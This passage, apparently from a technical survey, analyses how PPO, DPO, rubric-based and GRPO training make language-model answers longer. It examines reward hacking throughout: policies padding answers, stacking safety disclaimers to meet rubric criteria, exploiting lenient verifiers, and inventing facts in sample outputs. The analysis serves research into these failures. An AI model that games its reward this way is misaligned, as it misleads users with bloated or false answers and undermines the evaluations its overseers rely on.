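| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

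Singhal and colleagues call the last row a within-batch correlation, but each batch consists of eight answers to one prompt, so it is a within-prompt correlation and can be compared directly with the values Lamparth and colleagues found in five other reward models. Those values ranged from −0.06 to 0.17, so the 2023 study's reward models were unusually biased.

The correlations are much stronger than the mild imbalance toward longer answers in the comparison data would suggest. On WebGPT, the reward model also learned little besides length. Nakano and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. If that is roughly the highest achievable accuracy, the reward model closed only a third of the gap between the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer and 73%. Increasing the reward model from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised accuracy only slightly.

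To see how the bias arises, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs (passes through the data) and recorded how much higher the preferred answer scored than the other answer in each training pair. They define the model's confidence on a pair as the average of this difference over all epochs but the first. For most pairs it stayed near zero, so the reward model learned almost nothing about them. For the rest, confidence closely tracked length. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when confidence was strongly positive and the shorter one when it was strongly negative. They suggest that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is the preferred one, dominate the training.

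This pattern shows that the models relied on length, but not why. Any reward model that mostly measures length will score two answers far apart when their lengths are very different, and will rank them correctly only when the longer answer won. Removing the easy pairs is a more direct test of the cause. When the researchers retrained on roughly the half of the data with low confidence, the correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three datasets. The easy pairs seem to explain part of the bias on Stack, but not much of it on WebGPT or RLCD.

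Another experiment suggests that the reward model, rather than PPO, causes the growth. The researchers trained a reward model on preferences for harmless answers, where the preferred answer is often a short refusal. Its reward had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. The answers eventually started to look strange, so this reward also had weaknesses.

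### Attempts to hold length down

Singhal and colleagues tried to limit length by changing either PPO or the reward model's training data. Four of the changes were to PPO:

- They tripled the KL coefficient to 0.12.
- They rescaled rewards by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. Since rescaling scores is equivalent to changing the KL coefficient, this partly repeats the first change.
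- They discarded answers above a length threshold and put other answers from the batch in their place, so the policy never learned from long ones.
- They added a length penalty, $R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$, where $N$ is roughly the SFT model's average length and $\sigma$ is again a running standard deviation of the reward.

The penalty subtracts $\sigma/N$ per token. If reward and length have a correlation of $\rho$ and lengths vary by $s$ tokens among answers to the same prompt, the reward model adds about $\rho\sigma/s$ per token. A fixed penalty therefore removes the length incentive only if $s$ happens to equal $\rho N$, which is 72 tokens for WebGPT. If lengths vary less than that, longer answers still earn more reward after the penalty, and if they vary more, shorter answers do.

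The other three changes were to the data. Balancing drops pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often within each 10-token range of length difference. Augmentation adds 25% more pairs, in which an answer to the pair's prompt beats an answer taken from a different prompt. The third change is the training on low-confidence pairs described above. Each cell below shows the average answer length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO. A dash means there was no usable result.

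| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Higher KL coefficient | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Omitting long answers | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Balanced data | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Augmented data | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
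| Low-confidence pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

On WebGPT, reward scaling, omitting long answers and augmentation each removed 90 to 100 of the 130 tokens that PPO had added. The win rate hardly changed, so most of the extra length did not make these judges prefer the answers. On RLCD, every method that shortened answers lowered the win rate by at least 6 points. Length may have been useful in dialogue, where the SFT model's answers were short, or the methods may have suppressed other improvements along with length.

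The reward did not rise during training with the length penalty on WebGPT and Stack, or with long answers omitted on Stack and RLCD. Stricter versions of these interventions generally made convergence harder. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that PPO had few ways to raise the score other than increasing length. In the PPO runs that converged, length's share of the reward gain stayed about the same as under standard PPO. The formula for the optimal policy predicts the same result for a higher KL coefficient.

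Balancing the data reduced the reward models' correlation with length to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but on RLCD it stayed at 0.62. This may be because the RLCD reward model had learned to reward some kind of content, such as detail, that makes answers longer. Balancing also lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points on Stack and RLCD, and to 52.6% on WebGPT, barely better than guessing.

Augmentation did not reduce accuracy, and it lowered the correlation between length and reward to between 0.35 and 0.43. Yet on RLCD the policy's answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than under standard PPO. Training responds to how much reward each extra token adds, which a correlation does not measure. If augmentation spread the scores further apart, each extra token could have added more reward even as the correlation fell.

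Balancing on Stack gave the most encouraging result. The policy wrote 148 tokens on average, 55 fewer than the SFT model, and the judges preferred its answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. These judges tend to favor longer answers, so their bias should have worked against the balanced policy. The balanced reward model produced the better policy even though it was less accurate than the standard one (61.9% versus 70%). Accuracy on unbalanced pairs partly measures how well a model exploits length.

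The shorter answers on Stack may have won because standard PPO's answers ran into the token limit, and judges may prefer a complete short answer to a long one that breaks off. This can't fully explain the judges' preferences, because the policy trained on augmented data averaged 256 tokens and still won 58% of the time. The researchers report only length and win rate for these runs, so the shorter answers may also have won because of some other superficial feature.

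### What the comparison data covered

On WebGPT, PPO training capped answers at 156 tokens, while answers in the comparison data averaged 169. The reward model therefore over-rewarded length even though every answer it scored during PPO was shorter than the average answer annotators saw. Because its training data covered these lengths, this supports the view that the data confounded length with content.

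The Llama policy's answers also differed in other ways from those the reward model was trained on. Nakano and colleagues collected most of their comparisons from a 175-billion-parameter model that cited web pages, and they told annotators to consider first whether an answer contained unsupported claims. The Llama policy had no browser and cited nothing. Its answers therefore largely lacked the support for claims that annotators had cared about most, but length was still available to the reward model as a signal.

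Stack has a similar problem. The limit kept the policy's answers at 257 tokens, close to the comparison average of 236. But the votes were for answers on a public forum, often written by people who knew the subject. In one published sample, a user asks how to detect an unplugged power cord on Symbian, an old phone operating system. The SFT model replied with a list of links, and the policy wrote a detailed explanation for Android. A reward model that had learned that detailed answers get more votes would score the policy's reply higher. It would not have learned from the votes that a language model can write a detailed answer about the wrong system.

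RLCD is still the dataset where the policy most likely produced answers outside the range of lengths in the comparison data, since even the SFT model's answers were longer than the average comparison response (59 tokens against 45). RLCD's preference labels also came from the prompts used to generate the responses, not from people, so strictly speaking nobody had validated its reward model against human preferences at any length.

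The reward models probably got the size of the score differences wrong as well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gains of 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 predict that annotators would prefer the trained policy's answers about 69%, 71% and 72% of the time. The simulated judges preferred them less often in all three cases, at 58%, 58% and 63%. Part of this gap is an artifact, because applying the formula to an average gain overstates the win rate when gains vary between prompts, and because the judges are not the original annotators.

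None of these experiments shows whether people would have found the longer answers better. Dubois and colleagues compared the simulated judges with people on general instructions, and found that people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the judges 64%. Such agreement cannot reveal a bias that both share. In the researchers' own experiments, people preferred the longer answers of PPO policies, but the team could not tell whether the answers had become more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, their SFT model answered in one sentence that the German people did. After PPO on human preferences, the model wrote a paragraph of history that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, the city's mayor.

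## Direct preference optimization and length beyond the training data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, and the policy samples no responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how overoptimization would show up. It later showed up partly as length, with DPO policies writing answers about twice as long as those in their training data, even though the preferred answers in that data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

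### The implicit reward

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Only the policy and the reference model remain, and training can adjust the policy until it predicts the annotators' choices. For a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

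$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Researchers call $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ the implicit reward, because it plays the part of a reward model's score.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log ratio is a sum over the $|y|$ tokens of the response:

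$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the policy gives each token about 1% more probability than the reference model, which is a log ratio of 0.01. The log ratios sum to 1 over a 100-token response and 3 over a 300-token response. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 and 0.3, so the formula gives a 55% probability that annotators choose the longer response, even though the change per token is equally small in both.

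In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that summing rewards over tokens makes DPO verbose, even apart from any bias in the data. A small increase in the probability of every token widens the gap between the two rewards if the preferred response is longer, and reverses it if the preferred response is shorter. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out in *SimPO* that longer responses also contribute more terms to each update.

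There are two reasons to doubt that the sum explains all the length growth. First, DPO gives a pair less weight once its gap is wide, so long preferred responses soon lose some of their influence. Second, the sum would add no length bias if training reached the exact optimum. The implicit reward would then equal the annotators' reward plus a constant, and a long response would have smaller per-token ratios.

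### Answers twice as long as the training data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) published the first study of length growth under DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained the open model Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and on the Reddit summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues (TL;DR). They used beta values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and sampled 256 answers from each policy.

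| Mean tokens (standard deviation) | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses | 79.6 (74.0) | 37.9 (13.9) |
| Rejected responses | 75.7 (73.3) | 35.2 (13.4) |

The DPO policies' answers were about twice as long on average as either the preferred or the rejected responses in the training data, and lower values of beta gave longer answers. Most of the growth came early. In an HH run with beta at 0.1, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, while length and KL divergence kept rising.

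Park and colleagues describe these lengths as significantly outside the distribution of the comparison data. That description fits TL;DR better than HH. Twice the average TL;DR summary is 73 tokens, which is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Stiennon and colleagues had limited their models to 48 tokens, though tokenizers differ somewhat. Twice the average HH answer is about 155 tokens, only one standard deviation above the mean. If HH lengths are roughly lognormal, about a tenth of the training answers were longer than that. With 161,000 pairs in the dataset, annotators must have compared many long answers with each other.

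### The link between implicit reward and length

To find out what drove the growth, Park and colleagues computed the implicit reward on the comparison data and on answers the policy itself had written. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the comparison data, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. This is a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68, about as strong as the correlation in the reward models of Singhal and colleagues.

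This is the most direct evidence that a score can favor length on responses unlike those annotators compared while appearing unbiased on the comparison data. Testing on held-out pairs of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. If the comparison data had taught the policy to confuse length with content, we would expect the implicit reward to rise with length on that data too.

However, part of the link follows from the definition of the implicit reward. The average log ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, so it is never negative. The same holds at each token, so every additional token in the policy's own answers adds a positive amount to the implicit reward on average. Consider a policy that changes only its wording and has no preference for length. Suppose it diverges from the reference model by $k$ nats per token, and its answers average $m$ tokens with a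 standard deviation of $s$. For small $k$, the log ratio of a single token has a variance of about $2k$, and length explains a fraction

$$R^2 \approx \frac{k s^2}{k s^2 + 2m}$$

of the variance in implicit reward. With lengths like those in HH ($m = 78$, $s = 74$) and $k = 0.02$, or about 1.6 nats per answer, the fraction is 41%. This policy would produce a number in the middle of the reported range without writing longer answers at all.

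Park and colleagues also found the same 30 to 46% in policies they had trained with a length penalty, even though those policies' answers stayed much closer to the SFT model's length. A strong link between implicit reward and length is therefore not enough to make a policy verbose.

The lack of correlation between length and implicit reward on the comparison data is also hard to interpret. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that the average log ratio over responses typical of the reference model is the negative of a KL divergence, so each additional token in such responses lowers the implicit reward on average. A policy that has learned no preference for length should therefore give longer training responses lower rewards. If it gives long and short responses about the same reward, it may have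 learned some preference for length from the comparison data.

The built-in link does not explain every measurement, though. According to the formula, length should explain more of the variance as the policy moves further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite when they repeated the measurement with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained more when the KL budget was small, and much more in the smallest model than in the other two. The researchers suggest that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features such as length.

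Park and colleagues also argue that, because a DPO policy is the optimum for its own implicit reward, that reward must drive any exploitation. But the implicit reward is calculated from the policy, so even a randomly altered policy would be the optimum for its own implicit reward. A cleaner test would be to compute the implicit reward for short and long answers to the same prompt, all written by a third model. People would still have to judge whether the long answers were better.

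### Why the loss permits responses nobody compared

DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the comparison data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and annotators preferred A to B once and B to A once. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the loss reaches its minimum if the policy writes A and B half the time each, but also if it almost always writes C, which nobody compared. On a small artificial problem, they trained networks with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same implicit reward. All three moved substantial probability to outputs outside the data, while the probability of the compared outputs fell.

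Unlike PPO, DPO gets no feedback on the responses the policy currently generates. This lack of feedback does not explain why probability would shift toward long responses in particular. A plausible reason is that the network learns the slight preference for length in the data and extends it to responses the data do not cover.

The same team tested for overoptimization by training on TL;DR with all three methods at seven values of beta. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fit them well. With a loose KL constraint, policies performed best after a quarter of an epoch. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate, so it is of little use for choosing when to stop training.

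### Three changes to the loss

Park and colleagues added a length penalty of $\alpha$ per token to the training objective and derived the matching loss, which later papers call R-DPO. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference in implicit reward inside the DPO loss, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha |y_w| - \alpha |y_l|\big)$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, the length term adds 1, so the formula gives the annotators' choice a probability of 73% before training. The pair then gets a weight of 0.27 in the first update. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response.

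Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, changes the sum instead. It counts the tokens of the shorter response, $T_m = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$, draws that many tokens at random from each response, and adds up only their log ratios:

$$\Delta_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \log \frac{\pi(y_w^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^t \mid x)} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \log \frac{\pi(y_l^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^t \mid x)}$$

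where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sampled positions, $T_m$ in each. In the earlier example, with 300 and 100 tokens at 0.01 each, both sums are now 1 on average and the gap disappears.

SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, drops the reference model and uses the policy's average log probability per token as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

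The margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. $\beta$ only scales the reward, since SimPO has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy close to its starting point.

Lu and colleagues compared all of these methods. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and Pythia 2.8B on HH and TL;DR. In the table, GSM8K is a test of school mathematics, and the win rates are against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.

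| | Tulu 2: tokens | Tulu 2: GSM8K | HH: tokens, win rate | TL;DR: tokens, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 262 | 40.6 | – | – |
| DPO | 372 | 43.4 | 250, 74% | 54, 61% |
| R-DPO | 250 | 40.7 | 246, 69% | 47, 58% |
| SimPO | 336 | 29.6 | 15, 79% | 32, 33% |
| SamPO | 339 | 41.6 | 113, 83% | 70, 66% |

### What the corrections cost, and the length that remained

R-DPO controlled length on Tulu 2 but hardly at all on HH, although in Park and colleagues' own experiments it worked on both datasets, HH and TL;DR. They report that R-DPO had win rates close to 20% higher on HH, and 15% higher on TL;DR, than plain DPO policies with the same average answer length. But these comparisons used a low beta for R-DPO and a beta of 0.5 for plain DPO. The R-DPO policies had therefore also moved much further from the reference model, so the gains cannot be credited to the length term alone.

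When beta stays the same, the results are less favorable. Lamparth and colleagues read the TL;DR win rates at beta 0.05 as about 56% for plain DPO, and 45% and 44% for the two penalty strengths. Park and colleagues had called the decrease statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. I agree with Lamparth and colleagues because, with 256 answers per policy, a drop of 11 points is about 2.5 standard errors, though each setting is a single training run. GPT-4 tends to prefer longer text, so some of the drop may not reflect worse summaries. But Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2025 re-implementation by Yuan and colleagues on Llama-2-70B, which found shorter answers with no gain in quality, even on a benchmark that adjusts for length.

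The length penalty did not prevent overoptimization either. When Rafailov and colleagues added it to their 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still fell at high KL divergence, possibly faster than without the penalty. At low divergence, the penalized policy did worse than the standard one. Evidently, a DPO policy can still overfit the comparison data in other ways when length is controlled. Neither team tracked features such as expressed confidence, so their results do not show what changed instead.

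In one sample that Park and colleagues published, a user asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The DPO policy rambles about driver's manuals and plastic packaging, while the R-DPO policy answers briefly that a renter needs a license and at least 2.5 years of driving experience. The 2.5-year requirement looks invented. Park and colleagues chose the sample because GPT-4 preferred R-DPO's answer to the one in the dataset.

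SamPO makes DPO's sum independent of length, so comparing the two methods shows how much the sum contributes to longer answers. On Tulu 2, SamPO removed 33 of the 110 tokens that DPO had added, so most of the growth there had another cause. The obvious candidate is a preference for longer answers in the data. On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's.

The sum matters more when the preferred answers are short. Lu and colleagues built a subset of UltraFeedback in which the preferred answer was always the shorter one. DPO averaged 40.6 across five benchmarks when trained on this subset, compared with 52.0 when trained on the full data. SamPO reached 49.7 with the same subset, so most of the drop came from DPO's loss function rather than the data.

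Human evaluation also gives SamPO some support. Thirty annotators judged answers from a model with 72 billion parameters and found 78% acceptable after SamPO, 72% after DPO and 70% before either method was applied. Most work on length lacks an independent quality measure like this, although these results do not include the answers' lengths.

SimPO's average of 15 tokens on HH shows that normalizing for length can overcorrect. Where the dataset's preferred answer offered to give the user some links, the SimPO policy answered only "Sure!". GPT-4 still rated SimPO's answers better than the SFT model's 79% of the time, so a high win rate against a weak model is poor evidence of useful answers. The short answers may be partly due to the settings, since Meng and colleagues found that these methods need careful tuning.

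Meng and colleagues found length normalization essential, because without it the policy wrote long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log probability was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 under DPO and 0.34 under SimPO, which was similar to the SFT model's. Yet on a common chat benchmark, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of four settings, by up to 26%. The correlation describes how the policy scores existing text, while an answer's length depends on how likely the policy is to end it at each point. Training on long preferred answers can lower that probability with or without length normalization.

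Preference training had opposite effects on two accuracy tests. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its score on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 68.7 to 49.8 with DPO, 43.9 with R-DPO and 50.7 with SimPO. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose from 51.7 to between 59 and 61. Lu and colleagues started from the same model and saw no drop on GSM8K with any of these methods, so the loss in mathematics probably depends on the training data and settings.

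### Newer variants and newer data

DPO does not always lengthen answers. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers averaged 421 tokens before DPO and 422 after. They attribute this to the extensive preference training the model had already received from Meta. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, still lists growing length as a systematic effect of both RLHF and DPO. It presents SimPO's normalization as a direct remedy, but the 26% increase above is a reason to doubt this.

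Researchers have continued to propose corrections. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that making the loss less sensitive to length shortened answers by 10 to 40%, and *BA-DPO* (2026) proposes a bias-adjusted DPO. Not every new variant shortens answers. Lamparth and colleagues found that the largest gain from LMPO, a 2025 method, coincided with its longest answers, on a benchmark that did not control for length.

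The comparison data have changed as well. In HH, preferred answers were 5% longer than rejected ones. Developers now often build pairs by taking the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a weaker model, and the gap can then be far larger. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) measured it for several pairs of models:

| Preferred / rejected answers from | Preferred answer longer | Median difference in characters |
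|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma2-27B / Gemma2-9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo2-7B / OLMo2-1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo2-32B / OLMo2-1B | 44% | −8 |

With the Qwen and Gemma pairs, a policy can predict most preferences from length alone. A length-normalized loss reduced this problem. But one of the OLMo pairs still led to poor results on other tasks, even though its preferred and rejected answers hardly differed in length. The researchers therefore examined formatting, such as bold text and heading marks, and found that it alone distinguished preferred from rejected answers in another pair of models. A policy can still rely on formatting if the loss corrects only for length.

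## Rubrics, AI verifiers and answer checks as the reward

The rewards covered so far came from comparisons between responses, so a preference for length could enter through the annotators or the data. Developers now also train on rewards that score each answer without comparing it to others. For open-ended questions, a language model checks the answer against a list of criteria, and for mathematics, a program checks whether the final answer is correct. Answers often grow longer under both kinds of reward, even though neither usually includes a term for length.

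### Why a checklist pays for length

A rubric is a list of criteria for answers to one prompt, each with a weight. A language model acting as the verifier reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets. When all weights are positive, the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

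Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on medical and science questions using GRPO and rewards of this kind. They also classified nearly 13,000 criteria, from the rubrics for 500 prompts, by what each criterion requires. Criteria that reward the presence of some content carried 90.2% of the weight. More than half of that weight was for specific assertions, such as the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Criteria against errors or other unwanted content carried 8.6%.

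Such a rubric rewards length because an extra sentence can earn credit but rarely loses any. These rubrics had 26 criteria on average, so with equal weights each would be worth 0.038 of the reward. Suppose the policy adds ten sentences of related facts without knowing which facts the rubric lists. If two of them match, the reward rises by 0.077, and the other eight don't lower it unless they violate one of the few criteria against unwanted content. Even false sentences carry little penalty, because once an answer fails a criterion that forbids incorrect statements, more errors don't lower the reward further. The untrained model's answers already failed 64% of the correctness criteria by weight.

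The KL penalty was too weak to offset this. At the beta of 0.01 used in these runs, a reward gain of 0.038 multiplies the odds of a response by about 47 at the optimum. GRPO strengthens this effect further because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which is at most about 0.5 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

In the medical run with the more accurate of two verifiers, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. The gains came almost entirely from criteria that reward presence:

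| Criteria | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that reward presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| – specific assertions | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| – safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All against unwanted content | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| – correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety disclaimers improved most, probably because they are the easiest to learn. A model can add advice to see a doctor to almost any medical answer, but it needs particular knowledge to make a specific assertion.

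Mahmoud and colleagues report that, within a prompt, answer length had a correlation of 0.53 with the presence criteria met and about zero with the criteria against unwanted content. However, they compared answers from eight stages of training, and length and presence scores both rose over that time. This would produce a correlation even if longer answers scored no higher at any given stage. Testing whether they did would require comparing several answers from the same policy.

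### What judges thought of the longer answers

Three frontier models compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they judged without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02.

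The instructions for judging without the rubric favored short answers, though. Judges were to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness scale also deducts two points for one or two false claims and six for five or more. An answer with three times as many claims will therefore lose points even if each claim is just as likely to be true. This may explain most of the result, because the proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed as answers met more of the rubric (a correlation of −0.03). The number of incorrect claims did rise (0.18), so a patient reading the longer answer still sees more false statements.

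The decline was smaller on HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Answers grew only 1.7-fold, and the overall rating fell by 0.24. The researchers link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges rated these answers without them, so the smaller growth in length more likely explains the ratings.

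Medical and science experts had checked the judges' verdicts on single criteria and agreed with them fairly well. That check used answers from GPT-4 models and did not cover ratings of whole answers or the trained policy's longer answers.

A less accurate verifier increased the growth. With GPT-4o-mini, answers became 4.1 times as long on medical questions and 2.4 times as long on science questions, compared with 2.8 and 1.6 times with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or was just on the right topic, so loosely related text also earned rewards. By the end of the medical run, the three frontier models unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%, but answers still nearly tripled in length, so a better verifier doesn't fix a rubric that mainly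 rewards more content.

One remedy is to reward precision as well as coverage. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that a precision objective reduces reward hacking when rubrics supply the reward. Its necessity scale gives an answer full marks only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it. The judge has to decide which caveats and examples a reader needs, which is harder than checking whether the answer contains a fact.

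### Growth under every verifier, and one collapse

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) studied how accurate a verifier has to be. It trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and compared 12 language models as verifiers. In its runs on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with expert-written rubrics, the average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900 on both.

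This happened with every verifier they tried on PRBench, including one that agreed with the reference judges on 91% of the financial criteria. The errors of a particular verifier are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. What the runs had in common was the type of reward, the training algorithm and the lack of any effective KL penalty. (The settings listed a KL coefficient of 0.1, but it did not enter the objective.)

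The final length mostly reflects the 5,000-token limit. By the end of training, it cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. In one financial run, the share rose from 9% to 96%. With a higher limit, answers might have grown much longer.

Plesner and colleagues caution that their observations do not distinguish useful elaboration from incentives for verbosity or exploitation of the reward. The benchmark scores do not distinguish them either, because the reference judges graded with the same rubrics. In the medical experiment above, the same three judges reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric.

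In one run, answers shrank instead of growing, from 808 tokens to about one token within 40 steps. That run trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on HealthBench with LFM2 24B as the verifier. LFM2's verdicts matched the reference judge's on only about half of the criteria, which is close to chance. An 8-billion-parameter model improved slightly with the same verifier, so a bad verifier alone is not enough to cause a collapse. The study does not establish what else was needed.

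*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that training with a rubric and no length penalty made responses grow without bound, while ordinary GRPO in the same setting, with a reward for the outcome alone, shrank them almost to nothing.

### Answer checks and the normalization in GRPO

In mathematics, the reward is typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Padding doesn't increase this reward, but longer reasoning can, because the model writes out its reasoning before the answer and more tokens leave room for more steps and for checking them. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Its responses grew longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of better reasoning.

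Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO itself may have caused part of this growth. They point out that developers often drop the KL penalty when a fixed rule supplies the reward, because there is no learned reward model that could become less accurate as the policy drifts. Without the penalty, nothing keeps the policy's responses near their original length.

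GRPO averages its loss over the tokens of each response. Leaving out clipping, its update for a group of $G$ responses is

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$ and $|y_i|$ its length. The division by $|y_i|$ weakens the update for long responses. Suppose that the policy makes an early mistake, so that its answer will be wrong whether it stops after 200 tokens or after 1,000. Both versions have an advantage of −1, but training pushes down the short one with a weight of 1/200 and the long one with a weight of 1/1,000. The long version therefore becomes more likely relative to the short one, although neither earns any reward. Without the division, both would have the same weight, and the updates would on average leave the odds between them unchanged.

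After a good start, the effect reverses because short correct answers now receive the stronger push. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so the two effects can largely cancel out on average. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the bias minor in GRPO for a similar reason, but finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm in which correct answers dominate the updates and responses shrink.

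To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation from GRPO, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew along with the reward under both, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy.

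Because they removed both divisions at once, the result does not show how much the division by length contributed. Dividing by the standard deviation can also affect response length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Dividing by the standard deviation made responses grow faster early in training, when the models earned only rewards of 0 and 0.1. The same growth appeared when the models were trained only on negative advantages, but not when they were trained only on positive ones.

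The size of the effect is uncertain. In a small test in *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO left correct answers at 212 tokens and lengthened wrong ones from 281 to 295. Wrong answers were already longer before training, so a length gap between wrong and correct answers, like the one *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found under GRPO, is weak evidence of bias on its own.

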